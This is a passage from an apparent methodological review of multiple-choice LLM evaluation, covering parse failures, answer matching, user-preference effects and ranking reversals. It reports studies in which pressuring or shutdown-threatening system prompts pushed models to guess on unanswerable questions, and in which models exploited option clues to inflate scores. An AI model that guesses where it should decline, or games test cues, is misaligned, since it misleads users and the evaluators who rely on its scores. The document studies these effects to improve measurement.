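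The guarantee disappears when the correct answer is not permitted, and an insistent prompt can cause the same problem. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave 11 models 291 tasks, three times each. In one condition, a harmless system message came with an added order at the end of each task. Accuracy fell significantly in 8 of the 11 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, dropping 26.9 points from 84.4% to 57.5%, followed by Grok 4.20 with 17.0 points and GPT-5.4 with 15.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Gemma 2 2B had no significant loss. (Gemma 3 27B's loss of 5.5 points would not pass the stricter threshold that Kumar used in the main experiment, which would leave seven.)

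These totals reflect more than the effect of forcing a letter. Only 133 of the tasks included the instruction to "Answer ALL questions directly with a letter choice", along with instructions not to refuse or claim that information was missing. Those 133 tested whether a model could recognize an unanswerable question. Another 125 asked the model to find errors in a draft solution after being told that the solution was correct. The remaining 33 tested whether the model would ask about an ambiguous request despite being instructed not to.

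Kumar's breakdown by question type comes from a related condition, in which the system message threatened the model, for example with shutdown, and then gave the same orders. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as before on answerable questions, but its accuracy on unanswerable ones fell from 100% to 15.7% because it usually gave a letter when the correct response was to decline. For Gemini, the 133 letter tasks account for about 72% of the total loss in that condition. The threat alone made almost no difference, so the pattern probably holds for the harmless message too, although Gemini's overall loss there was larger.

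This isn't evidence that asking for a letter makes models worse at ordinary exam questions, where one of the options is supposed to be right. DeepSeek's accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. But real benchmarks contain faulty questions, and some of the statistics questions McGee and colleagues used depended on information missing from the prompt. Forcing a letter turns a visible refusal into a guess, which is sometimes correct. An option such as "cannot be determined" solves this if the answer key marks it correct for unanswerable questions.

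### Removing the options

Answer matching avoids letters. The model gets the question without the options and replies in its own words. A second model gets the question, the reply and a reference answer, and judges whether the reply means the same as the reference. This works for the *fedha* question, because "one" is a complete answer, but not for a question that begins "Which of these statements", because it can't be answered without the options.

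Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for this method in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, partly because multiple-choice options contain too many clues to the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. A model that does see the question could also use these clues, but may not.

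They then tested how well several scoring methods matched the true correctness of Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers to competition maths problems. The table shows agreement as Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching with a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching with a reference, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
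| DeepSeek V3 as judge, no reference | 0.72 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, options not shown | 0.07 |

The method in the last row is close to the one Malik and colleagues used for Cloe, and its poor result fits what happened to their original model.

Most of the disagreements behind the low figure for multiple choice were questions on which the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided. Chandak and colleagues count these as errors because they want to measure what a model can produce. But for software that sorts emails into four queues, the task is to choose from a list, so the multiple-choice result would be the relevant one.

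People graded models' free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models, asked to match those answers against the reference answers, agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored about 60%. Matching cost no more than multiple choice because models wrote longer replies when they had options to compare with their own answers.

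These results cover only questions that had a single correct answer and made sense without the options. Selecting for these removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and maths questions. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or several answers at once. The judge in the study by Yeom and colleagues accepted many wrong choices even though it had the answer key, so a new matcher needs its own check against human graders.

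Answer matching removes the failures that come from asking for a letter, but a model can still refuse or run out of tokens. A matcher will normally mark such a reply wrong, as strict scoring does. A benchmark that switches to free-form answers should still report how many replies contained no answer.

### How much the options help

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared scores with and without options in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Some gain is expected from guessing alone. If a model answers a share $A_{FT}$ of the questions correctly in free text and guesses the rest among $k$ options, it should score

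$$A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}.$$

Raman and colleagues calculate the multiple-choice score a model would be expected to get if it answered correctly the questions it can solve in free text and guessed at random on the rest. They subtract this from the actual multiple-choice score and call the difference exploitation. A model that scores 60% in free text should reach 70% with four options, so a score of 85% would mean 15 points of exploitation.

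When large reasoning models were given the options before reasoning, their scores rose by much more than guessing could explain. Part of such a gain can have a harmless explanation. For example, a model that makes a small arithmetic error can pick the option nearest its result if that result is not listed. Raman and colleagues allowed for this and still found an advantage.

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct, which was sometimes the right answer. Even when models had first reasoned without the options, most lost 10 to 20 points. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model chose the new option only 58% of the time when it was correct, which suggests that it often settled for the most plausible of the others. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably help. The paper's conference summary adds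 that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to the mistake it made.

### The case for keeping letters

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues argue for the opposite change, from free answers to multiple choice. When they ran open models on GSM8K, a noticeable share of the answers marked wrong were replies their script could not parse. Models repeated themselves, left the answer unmarked, or wrote a program instead of solving the problem. They therefore made the test multiple choice, using wrong answers from 60 models as the incorrect options, and took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the letters.

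Scores on the new version had an average correlation of 0.86 with the original scores, across ten versions with different options and orders. The correlation fell to 0.71 when random numbers replaced the models' wrong answers as options, so the choice of wrong options matters. A correlation across models that range from very weak to strong doesn't show that the test ranks two similar models correctly.

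This evidence conflicts less with the exploitation results than it seems to, because first-token scoring gave the models no chance to work through the options in writing, and Raman and colleagues found the large gains where models could do so. But parsing problems are a weaker reason to avoid free answers than they were in 2024, because a matcher can identify the answer in many replies where a text pattern can't.

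Free-text answers can also cause problems when they have to fit a category. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined how often six leading models recommended less urgent medical care than a patient needed. On the four cases behind a widely reported failure rate, the models did so 21% of the time when they had to choose a letter and 50% of the time when they answered the same messages freely. Every free-text "miss" recommended seeking care the same day, and most were conditional plans that depended on the patient's next message. The grading put these answers in a category that counted as a failure, so the 50% rate is not necessarily more accurate.

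Raman and colleagues offer a compromise that still requires a letter answer. The model first reasons about the question without seeing the options, then receives them and must reply with a single letter. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models could reason only before seeing the options. But most reasoning models can't be stopped from reasoning again once the options appear. The test was possible for the Qwen3 models because they have a setting that turns reasoning off, but anyone comparing many developers' models can't assume that each has such a setting.

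## Whether user preferences and other added context cause more failures

A benchmark prompt usually contains a question, its options and perhaps a format instruction. In everyday use, a chatbot receives more text, such as instructions from the company that runs it (the system prompt), earlier conversation and saved facts about the user. Users can also save preferences, such as "I prefer detailed explanations", which the software adds to their prompts. If this extra text makes models less likely to return a letter, benchmarks run without it overstate how reliably models answer in practice.

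Direct evidence is limited. In an appendix to their study of personalization, Okite and colleagues compared delivery failures in 12 models with and without a user preference. Ten failed more often with a preference, and in eight of those the failure rate rose by more than 40%. Most other studies of added context measure accuracy, which can fall even when every reply contains a clear letter.

### Failures with and without a preference

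The comparison uses PERG, which Okite and colleagues built to test whether models stay accurate when they adapt to a user. Of its 7,208 multiple-choice questions, 5,170 come from 21 MMLU subjects, 1,221 from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each question comes with one relevant preference about how to present the answer, such as "I prefer answers that provide cultural context" or a preference for concise replies. None of these preferences should change which option is correct.

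The published figure for each model is the relative change in its failure rate,

$$\frac{F_{\text{pref}} - F_{\text{none}}}{F_{\text{none}}},$$

where $F_{\text{pref}}$ and $F_{\text{none}}$ are the rates with and without a preference. A 40% increase could mean a rise from 0.5% to 0.7%, or about 14 more failures on the whole test. It could also mean a rise from 20% to 28%, which is almost 580 more. The relative change doesn't distinguish a curiosity from a serious problem.

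The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. If preferences made no difference and each model were equally likely to get better or worse, 10 or more of the 12 would get worse only about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the models as independent, but several belong to the same families.

It's also unclear which instruction the models failed to follow. Okite and colleagues conclude that adapting to preferences impairs instruction-following, but they only asked the model "Which of the options best answers the question?" and listed the options with letters. They never told it to reply with a letter. A model that answered in a sentence had arguably done what the user wanted, even if the parser found no option. Explicitly requesting a letter might reduce these failures, or it might cause more of them by conflicting with the user's preference.

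In the preference condition, the system prompt also included the instruction "Tailor your answer to their preference." The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of a preference and an instruction to follow it. A chatbot that only stores the preference as background information might behave differently.

### How a preference could displace the letter

A model can't fully satisfy both a prompt that says "reply with one letter" and a saved user preference that says "I prefer detailed explanations". It could answer the *fedha* question with "A" and ignore the preference. It could add an explanation after the letter, which only a loose parser can read. Or it could explain Swahili spelling at length and never name an option.

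A preference for short answers should make models more likely to return a single letter, which is the shortest possible answer. PERG includes preferences for both detail and brevity, so its overall figures may average a harmful effect with a helpful one.

Two experiments from 2026 support parts of this explanation, although neither used preferences with multiple-choice questions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. The rules set things such as the essay's length, its closing sentence and which words it had to include or avoid, and a program checked each one. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays with ten rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. Gemini Flash did best at 80 rules, following all of them in 1.9% of essays.

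Some decline is unavoidable, because more rules mean more chances to break one. But if Sonnet 5 followed each rule independently and equally reliably, its result with ten rules implies a success rate of about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, it would have followed all 80 rules in roughly 60% of its essays. The rules must have interfered with one another, partly because all the required words had to fit within the same word limit.

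One preference and one format instruction are far fewer than 80 rules, so the number of instructions alone is unlikely to cause many failures there. It could more plausibly cause them in a commercial system prompt with dozens of instructions. However, a request for one letter directly contradicts a preference for detailed explanations, and Eliav did not test contradictory rules.

With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. PERG always put the preference in the system prompt and the question in the user's message, so swapping them might change the failure rate.

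Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested whether a model would obey an instruction or continue a conflicting pattern in the conversation. In one condition, the user told the model to answer every question with "USA". Up to 50 invented exchanges followed, in which the assistant answered "EU" instead. The model then received a new question.

The 13 models followed five instructions of this kind, which required a fixed word or sentence, 27% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B followed them 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. When the instruction was a task, such as translating into Russian after earlier replies in French, the average was 43%.

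Follow-up tests on three models suggest that short, repetitive answers are easier to disrupt. When told to label each question "science" or "humanities", the models followed the pattern instead of the instruction about as readily as when told to give a fixed phrase, even though labeling required reading the question. They followed the instruction more reliably when it called for a few sentences of varied text. A one-letter answer seems closer to the short, repetitive kind.

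This is only loosely comparable to a saved preference, because the pressure came from the assistant's own apparent behaviour. In the fixed-word tests, the pattern was also as short as the instructed answer. A long conversation full of detailed explanations, followed by a question that asks for one letter, would be a closer match. By the same logic, a history of letter-only replies could make models follow the requested format more reliably.

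Hermes-4 70B followed the fixed-word instructions 2% of the time when it answered directly and 68% of the time when it reasoned first, though it sometimes reached the right decision in its reasoning and then wrote the wrong word. Reasoning may also explain the two exceptions in the PERG comparison, Qwen3-8B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which both reason before they answer, but two models are too few to be confident.

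### What PERG's breakage rate includes

PERG's main result concerns accuracy. Okite and colleagues take the questions that a model answered correctly without a preference and calculate how many it gets wrong with one. If $Q^*$ is the set of questions that were originally correct, the breakage rate is

$$B = 1 - \frac{\text{number in } Q^* \text{ still correct with the preference}}{\text{number in } Q^*}.$$

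With one relevant preference, the rate was 26% for Mistral-7B and 5% for GPT-4.1. (They tested GPT-4.1 on only 3,000 of the questions to save money.)

It would be easy to read 26% as the share of answers lost because the model stopped giving letters. But a question can count as broken for two reasons. Let $u$ be the share of originally correct questions on which the parser finds no answer once the preference is added, and $w$ the share on which it finds a wrong answer. Under strict scoring,

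$$B = u + w.$$

A rate of 26% could mean that 20% of responses failed to give a single answer letter and 6% gave the wrong letter, or that all 26% gave the wrong letter.

PERG didn't use strict scoring, so missing answer letters are even less likely to explain its breakage rate. A fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B extracted the answers, and GPT-4o-mini handled replies that did not refer clearly to an option. If the extraction worked well, the breakage rate mainly reflects cases where the model chose a different option.

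Extraction errors were still possible. The fine-tuned extractor was 99.5% accurate on 1,300 validation examples, but these came from an earlier study and not from PERG, where replies were shaped by user preferences. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to give the letter of the matching choice, with no option for reporting that nothing matched. A reply that discussed every option without choosing one could therefore have been assigned a letter, right or wrong.

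At least some of the broken answers were wrong choices that any reasonable parser could read. One TruthfulQA question asks whether evil spirits can possess people. Without a stated preference, the model chose B, that possession isn't real. When the user preferred answers with context and background, the model discussed various cultural beliefs and then chose E, that people can be possessed.

The breakage rate also counts only changes for the worse. Okite and colleagues publish another measure, performance variation, which is one minus the number of questions correct in both conditions divided by the number correct in at least one. Writing it as $V$, the number of newly correct answers, as a share of the originally correct ones, is

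$$G = \frac{1-B}{1-V} - 1.$$

The table applies this to six models. All figures are percentages of the questions that the model answered correctly without a preference.

| Model | Became wrong | Became correct | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | −13.6 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 | 44.4 | +22.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 16.7 | 19.9 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 5.0 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
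| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | −1.2 |

For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the gains nearly cancel the losses. Janus-7B has one of the worst breakage rates in the study, yet it got far more questions right with a preference than without one. Its developers trained it on system messages that describe user preferences, so the prompt without a preference may have been the unusual one for this model.

### Why some breakage is only noise

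Even a preference that had no effect would usually produce some breakage. Imagine 100 questions, 80 of which a model answers correctly 95% of the time and 20 of which it answers correctly 40% of the time. On a first run, it gets 84 right on average. On a second run with the same prompt, it gets about 75 of those 84 right again. The breakage rate is 10%, although nothing has changed. (The model also gets about nine new questions right, so its accuracy is the same.)

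PERG reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most probable token instead of sampling. An identical prompt will then usually produce the same answer. But almost any added sentence changes the probabilities slightly, which can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. Rerunning the original prompt would therefore understate the noise. The right control is a prompt with a neutral sentence about as long as the preference.

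PERG's irrelevant-preference condition comes fairly close to such a control. Its prompt listed five preferences unrelated to the questions, including one for vegan skincare and one against team-building retreats. Llama 3.3 70B's breakage rate was 5.5% with these preferences and 5.6% with a single relevant one. Mixtral 8x7B's rates were 17.8% and 17.3%. For these two models, the preference's content seems to have mattered little. Mistral-7B's rate was 20.6% with irrelevant preferences and 26.3% with a relevant one, so about six points might be due to the relevant preference itself.

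The control is imperfect because it replaced one preference with five. Two of the five also contradicted each other, with the user both disliking and preferring self-paced learning.

Okite and colleagues also tested a remedy called Pref-Aligner, in which the model first answers without seeing the preference and a second call then edits the reply to suit the user. This cut breakage from 5.6% to 1.1% for Llama 3.3 70B but raised it from 26.3% to 30.9% for Mistral-7B, so the extra step can damage a correct answer when the editing model is weak. In a product that needs a letter, the software could save the letter from the first reply and let the second call change only the explanation.

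### When added context changes the answer but not its format

Evidence from newer models suggests that missing answer letters are not a large problem, at least when answer extraction is tolerant. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the chat websites, which add hidden system prompts and other processing. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points lower on the websites, across nine benchmarks and five runs per question.

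The scorer extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies overall. Each access route supplied about half of the replies, so even if every failure had occurred on the websites, failures could explain only a few tenths of a point of the 3.4-point gap. The rest must have come from replies that the scorer could read.

This is good evidence that the ordinary context of a chat website doesn't stop current models from giving an answer. It is weaker evidence that they follow a strict format, because the scorer looked for answers first with text patterns and then with GPT-4o-mini. The 99.9% also covers only runs that qualified for the analysis, and some of the benchmarks were not multiple choice. The most important limitation for the question of preferences is that the researchers switched off memory and other personalization features.

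They also added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. The probability that two runs were both right or both wrong on a question fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%. The accuracy gap hardly changed. The longer instructions seem to have made the answers less consistent without making them much less accurate on average.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found the same pattern with meaningless context. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks, and sampled 20 replies per question with the words and 20 without. To isolate the effect of the words, they subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce.

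On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose by 0.3 points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by 2.4 points on average. Its accuracy fell by 10.0 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 3.6 points overall and by 47.3 points on its worst-affected tenth. Different models had trouble with different questions, so nobody could have identified the vulnerable questions from their text alone.

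For GPT-5.4, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors on questions where accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On the MMLU-Pro questions where accuracy dropped, 61.6% of the new errors were miscalculations, and the rest were wrong rules, wrong facts or answers to a different problem. None were classified as other or unclear errors, the category that would presumably have included missing answers. Irrelevant context therefore seems to have caused mistakes in solving the questions rather than missing answers.

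Preferences can also change which option a model selects. *PairPref* (2026) measures how often models base a multiple-choice selection on a stored preference that shouldn't apply. When the preferences were listed in the system prompt, the rate was 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 14.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 57.4% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 20.1% when the preferences appeared in earlier conversation turns. Better parsing would not fix these errors, because the selections themselves are wrong.

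Two studies of user profiles don't establish whether scores fell because models gave wrong answers or because they gave none. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a user's age, profession, health, emotional state and other attributes, then asked questions to which these details were irrelevant. Accuracy on questions adapted from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K fell by up to 4.3%. The scoring required an exact match, so it counted missing answers as wrong.

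Some models turned factual answers into personal advice, and such replies could easily omit the answer letter. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary references to the user, GPT-5.4 mini scored 97.3 when given a user profile, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0. When Haiku had both a profile and retrieved conversations, asking it to consider first whether it needed this information raised its score from 15.6 to 91.0. A similar step might help models keep to the answer format, but the experiment did not measure that.

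Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste questions into their own accounts. On two MMLU questions, the answers users received varied more than those from repeated API calls. The researchers chose these questions because the models' answers to them already varied, so the spread on typical questions is probably smaller. A few replies had no known answer, but the study did not examine whether personal accounts produced more such replies.

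A larger simulation ran 514 MMLU questions for ten invented users with different profiles or chat histories. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without user information. Because the comparison included repeated runs, ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the drop. The drop could still have come from wrong choices, failures to return a single letter, or both.

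### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would test models on the same questions with and without a user preference, repeat each prompt, keep every reply, and score each one both strictly and tolerantly. Every prompt would include the same explicit instruction to reply with one letter.

It would need at least five versions of the prompt:

- no added text
- a neutral sentence about as long as a preference
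- a preference for detailed explanations
- a preference for short answers
- a preference unrelated to the question, such as one for vegan skincare

The extractor should be able to return "no answer", and it should not be told which version of the prompt produced the reply. People should check its output for every version, because it might misread long explanations more often than short replies. Running the test both with and without an instruction to follow the preference would separate two effects that PERG combined.

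The table gives invented results for two models. Each model answers 1,000 questions ten times under each condition, and each figure is a percentage of those 10,000 replies.

| Model and added text | Readable, strict | Correct, strict | Readable, tolerant | Correct, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, neutral sentence | 97.9 | 78.3 | 99.8 | 79.7 |
| P, wants detail | 88.0 | 69.5 | 99.5 | 78.6 |
| Q, neutral sentence | 97.9 | 78.3 | 99.8 | 79.7 |
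| Q, wants detail | 97.5 | 69.5 | 99.7 | 71.2 |

Under strict scoring, the preference lowers each model's score by 8.8 points, but for different reasons. Model P loses only 1.1 points with tolerant scoring, so the other 7.7 points came from answers that the strict parser could no longer read. Model Q's delivery rate hardly changes, but it loses 8.5 points even with tolerant scoring because more of its letters are wrong.

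Missing answers, rather than wrong choices, may explain part of P's remaining 1.1-point loss. The share of P's replies with no recoverable answer rose from 0.2% with the neutral sentence to 0.5%. Missing answers could account for up to 0.5 points of the loss, but only if P would have got all of the 0.5% right and none of the 0.2%. The true contribution is probably smaller.

Repeated runs would also help show how much of the breakage rate could be due to the preference. Suppose P gets 6% of its originally correct answers wrong when it sees the same prompt again, 7% with the neutral sentence and 9% with the preference (these figures are also invented). Only about two points of the 9% could then be due to the preference, but a study that ran each prompt once would report the full 9%.

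The rarer failures are, the more questions a study needs to detect an increase. Detecting a rise from 10% to 14% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,000 independent replies per condition. Detecting the same 40% relative increase from 1% to 1.4% takes about 11,600. Asking one question ten times doesn't provide ten independent replies, so a study of models that rarely fail would need many questions as well as repeated runs. Using the same questions in each condition would somewhat reduce the number of replies needed.

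Comparing these preferences would test whether failures occur mainly because a preference conflicts with the instruction to give one letter. If so, a preference for detail should increase failures, while a preference for short answers should leave them unchanged or reduce them. If the skincare preference causes as many failures as the preference for detail, that conflict can't be the main cause. The neutral sentence would then show whether any added text has the same effect or only preferences do.

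## Whether parse failures change which model looks better

A strict score is the delivery rate multiplied by the conditional accuracy, so a model whose readable answers are more often right can still rank lower if it loses enough replies. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two models' conditional accuracies, with $a_1$ the higher, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their delivery rates. The first model ranks lower when

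$$d_1 a_1 < d_2 a_2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d_1 < d_2\,\frac{a_2}{a_1}.$$

The first model's break-even delivery rate is the second model's strict score divided by the first model's conditional accuracy. If the second model never fails and the two are right on 91% and 90% of their readable answers, the break-even rate is 98.9%, so the first model would fall behind if 1.2% of its replies were unreadable. If the figures are 80% and 60%, it would fall behind only if more than a quarter were unreadable.

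### A reversal on a cybersecurity test

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test about cyber threats, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 66.1% of its readable answers, while Foundation-Sec 8B, a much smaller model specialized in security, was right on 32.9%. Under strict scoring, which counts unreadable answers as wrong, Llama scored 24.7% and Foundation-Sec 27.8%. At 66.1% accuracy, Llama needed to give readable answers to about 42% of the questions (27.8/66.1) to match Foundation-Sec, but it did so for only about 37%.

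Llama's lost replies leave its possible score anywhere between 24.7% and 87.3%, so these figures don't prove that the strict order is false. But when Berriche and colleagues reran the test with standardized prompts and generation settings, and used an LLM judge to extract the answers, Llama scored 65.6% and Foundation-Sec 56.4%. Llama therefore seems to be the better model on this test, though by about 9 points rather than the 33-point gap in conditional accuracy.

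The table covers the seven models whose strict score and conditional accuracy differed by more than five points. All figures are percentages, and the delivery rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Delivery rate | Conditional accuracy | Strict score | Standardized rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 24 | 52.9 | 12.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 90 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
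| GPT-OSS 20B | 86 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 66.1 | 24.7 | 65.6 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 74 | 67.6 | 49.8 | 65.2 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 85 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 56.4 |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 1 | 17.6 | 0.2 | 45.0 |

Conditional accuracy, which leaves out unreadable replies, puts Llama and Foundation-Sec in the right order but misplaces Gemma 4. Of the seven models, Gemma 4 ranks fifth by conditional accuracy, sixth under strict scoring and first in the rerun. Leaving out unreadable replies therefore does not reliably correct a ranking.

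Unreadable replies also can't explain all of Foundation-Sec's improvement. Even if all of them had been correct, the model would have scored only 43.3% in the original run. The rest of the rise to 56.4% must come from answers that the first parser misread or from better replies to the new prompt.

### Thirty-six models and a "Final answer" line

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 36 open chat models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. They separated parse failures from matching errors for every model. The study used 15 tests, of which six are multiple-choice, four require an answer from a given text, and five are in mathematics.

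Each model could reason before writing its "Final answer:" line. The models always generated the most probable next token, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens. On the multiple-choice tests, a response counted as correct only if everything after "Final answer:" exactly matched the correct letter.

The researchers gave each question, reply and correct answer to an LLM judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to find out how many replies were really correct. Eleven people independently labelled 3,212 of the replies and agreed with the judge on 97.5% of them. On the six multiple-choice tests, agreement was between 96.3% and 97.5%. The judge is therefore accurate enough to establish a gap of 20 points, but not one of a point or two. The published agreement rates are broken down by test, not by model, so the judge could have graded some models more leniently than others.

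Parse failure rates varied widely between models. On MMLU, the pattern found no answer in 0.1% of replies from the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, but in 21.8% of replies from Llama-3 3B. Llama-3 3B's failure rate rose to 47.4% on MMLU-Pro. The smallest model, SmolLM-2 with 135 million parameters, had a parse failure rate of about 98% on every multiple-choice test.

The parse failure rate also depended on the test. OLMo-3 32B's rate was 1.6% on MMLU and 51.1% on GPQA. GPQA's science questions require more reasoning, so many of the model's replies to them probably reached the token limit before the final line.

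### What moved the ranking

The next table shows how pattern-based scoring changed seven models' results on the multiple-choice tests, compared with the judge's labels. The score changes are in percentage points, and the last column gives the average change in rank among the 36 models.

| Model | Total change | From parse failures | From matching | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | −13.1 | −8.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
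| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +6.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −19.3 | −0.7 | −18.6 | −13.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | −17.6 |

Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places, nearly all because of matching errors. Llama-3 3B lost 13.1 points, 8.5 of them to parse failures, but dropped only half a place on average. Gemma-3 4B climbed six places with almost the same score as before. A model's rank also depends on how many points the models ranked near it lose.

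Across the 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models for which the study gives these averages, parse failures caused about 15% of the net loss. Most of the reordering on multiple-choice tests in this study therefore comes from comparing answers with the key rather than from parse failures. There are exceptions on individual tests, such as GPQA, where OLMo-3 32B fell 11 places and parse failures caused 22.3 of the 25.9 points it lost.

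The same data allow a rare direct estimate of $b$, the accuracy on the lost replies. Llama-3 3B failed on 21.8% of MMLU questions and lost 11.7 points, so the judge must have found the right answer in about 54% of the replies that the pattern didn't match. Ministral-3 8B failed on 25.0% of GPQA questions but lost only 5.6 points, so its $b$ was about 22%. Two models with similar failure rates on different tests can therefore lose very different numbers of points.

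The extraction rule can change the ranking even within one model family. Jo and colleagues scored three Qwen3 models on MMLU and counted every failed extraction as wrong. With a strict pattern for phrases such as "the answer is C", the 8-billion-parameter model came first, followed by the 32-billion and then the 14-billion model. With a wider set of phrases, the 14-billion model led. With Answer Regeneration, in which the model gets its own reasoning back and answers again, the 32-billion model led with 87.1%, followed by the 14-billion model with 85.0% and the 8-billion model with 83.3%.

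Jo and colleagues find the last order more believable because larger models usually do better. That argument is weak by itself, since a test is useful only if it can contradict expectations. Stronger evidence comes from their sample of 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed. People read the reasoning in each reply to decide which answer the model had reached, and their judgments matched the regenerated answers far more often than the extracted ones.

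### A parse-failure rate of zero

The parse-failure rate alone would not have revealed the worst result in the 36-model study. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, SmolLM-2 1.7B had a parse-failure rate of 0.0%, yet pattern-based scoring lowered its accuracy by 79.2 points, entirely through matching errors. The model presumably wrote something other than the letter alone after "Final answer:", so the comparison failed every time.

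The line between parsing and matching is partly arbitrary. A parser that accepted only a single letter after "Final answer:" would have recorded these mismatches as parse failures. The score would have been the same, but the problem would have been visible in the failure rate.

A better check is to count how often the extracted text is exactly one of the permitted letters. The script already has the text, so this count is easy to add. For SmolLM-2 1.7B, it would probably have shown the problem within the first few questions. It misses cases where the parser extracts the wrong letter, and finding those requires comparing the extracted letters with the model's replies.

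A fallback judge has the same limitation if it is given only the replies that failed to parse. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with their small encoder judge, which they built by training the 210-million-parameter EuroBERT on about a million examples labelled by Nemotron. The judge takes the question, the reply and the correct answer, and returns a probability that the reply is correct.

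On the multiple-choice tests, pattern-based scoring agreed with the reference labels on 88.8% of replies. Using the encoder only when parsing failed raised agreement to 90.5%, and using it for every reply raised agreement to 97.7%. The fallback helped only a little because most errors were in replies that had parsed.

| Test | Text pattern | Encoder | Qwen-3 14B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.2 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
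| MMLU | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.7 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| GPQA | 68.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 |

The encoder matches the reference labels on nearly as many replies as a judge with about 70 times as many parameters, and it takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor. Leaving a model family's replies out of the training data hardly changed the encoder's accuracy on that family, so it should work on new models too.

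The encoder has two weaknesses that matter for rankings. It was trained and tested on Nemotron's labels, so copying that judge's mistakes would count as correct. It was also much less accurate on the replies where it was most needed. For OLMo-3 32B on GPQA, where half of the replies had no readable final line, it agreed with the reference labels only 77.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the text pattern.

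### Comparing a model with its own successor

Researchers often compare a model before and after further training, which can change where the model writes its answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with answers a program could check, and asked how much of their improvement on other subjects came from format. Lyu generated replies from each model and from the base model it was trained from, then scored the same replies with extractors from public code and with one that accepts a clearly stated answer either in the text or in a `\boxed{}` command.

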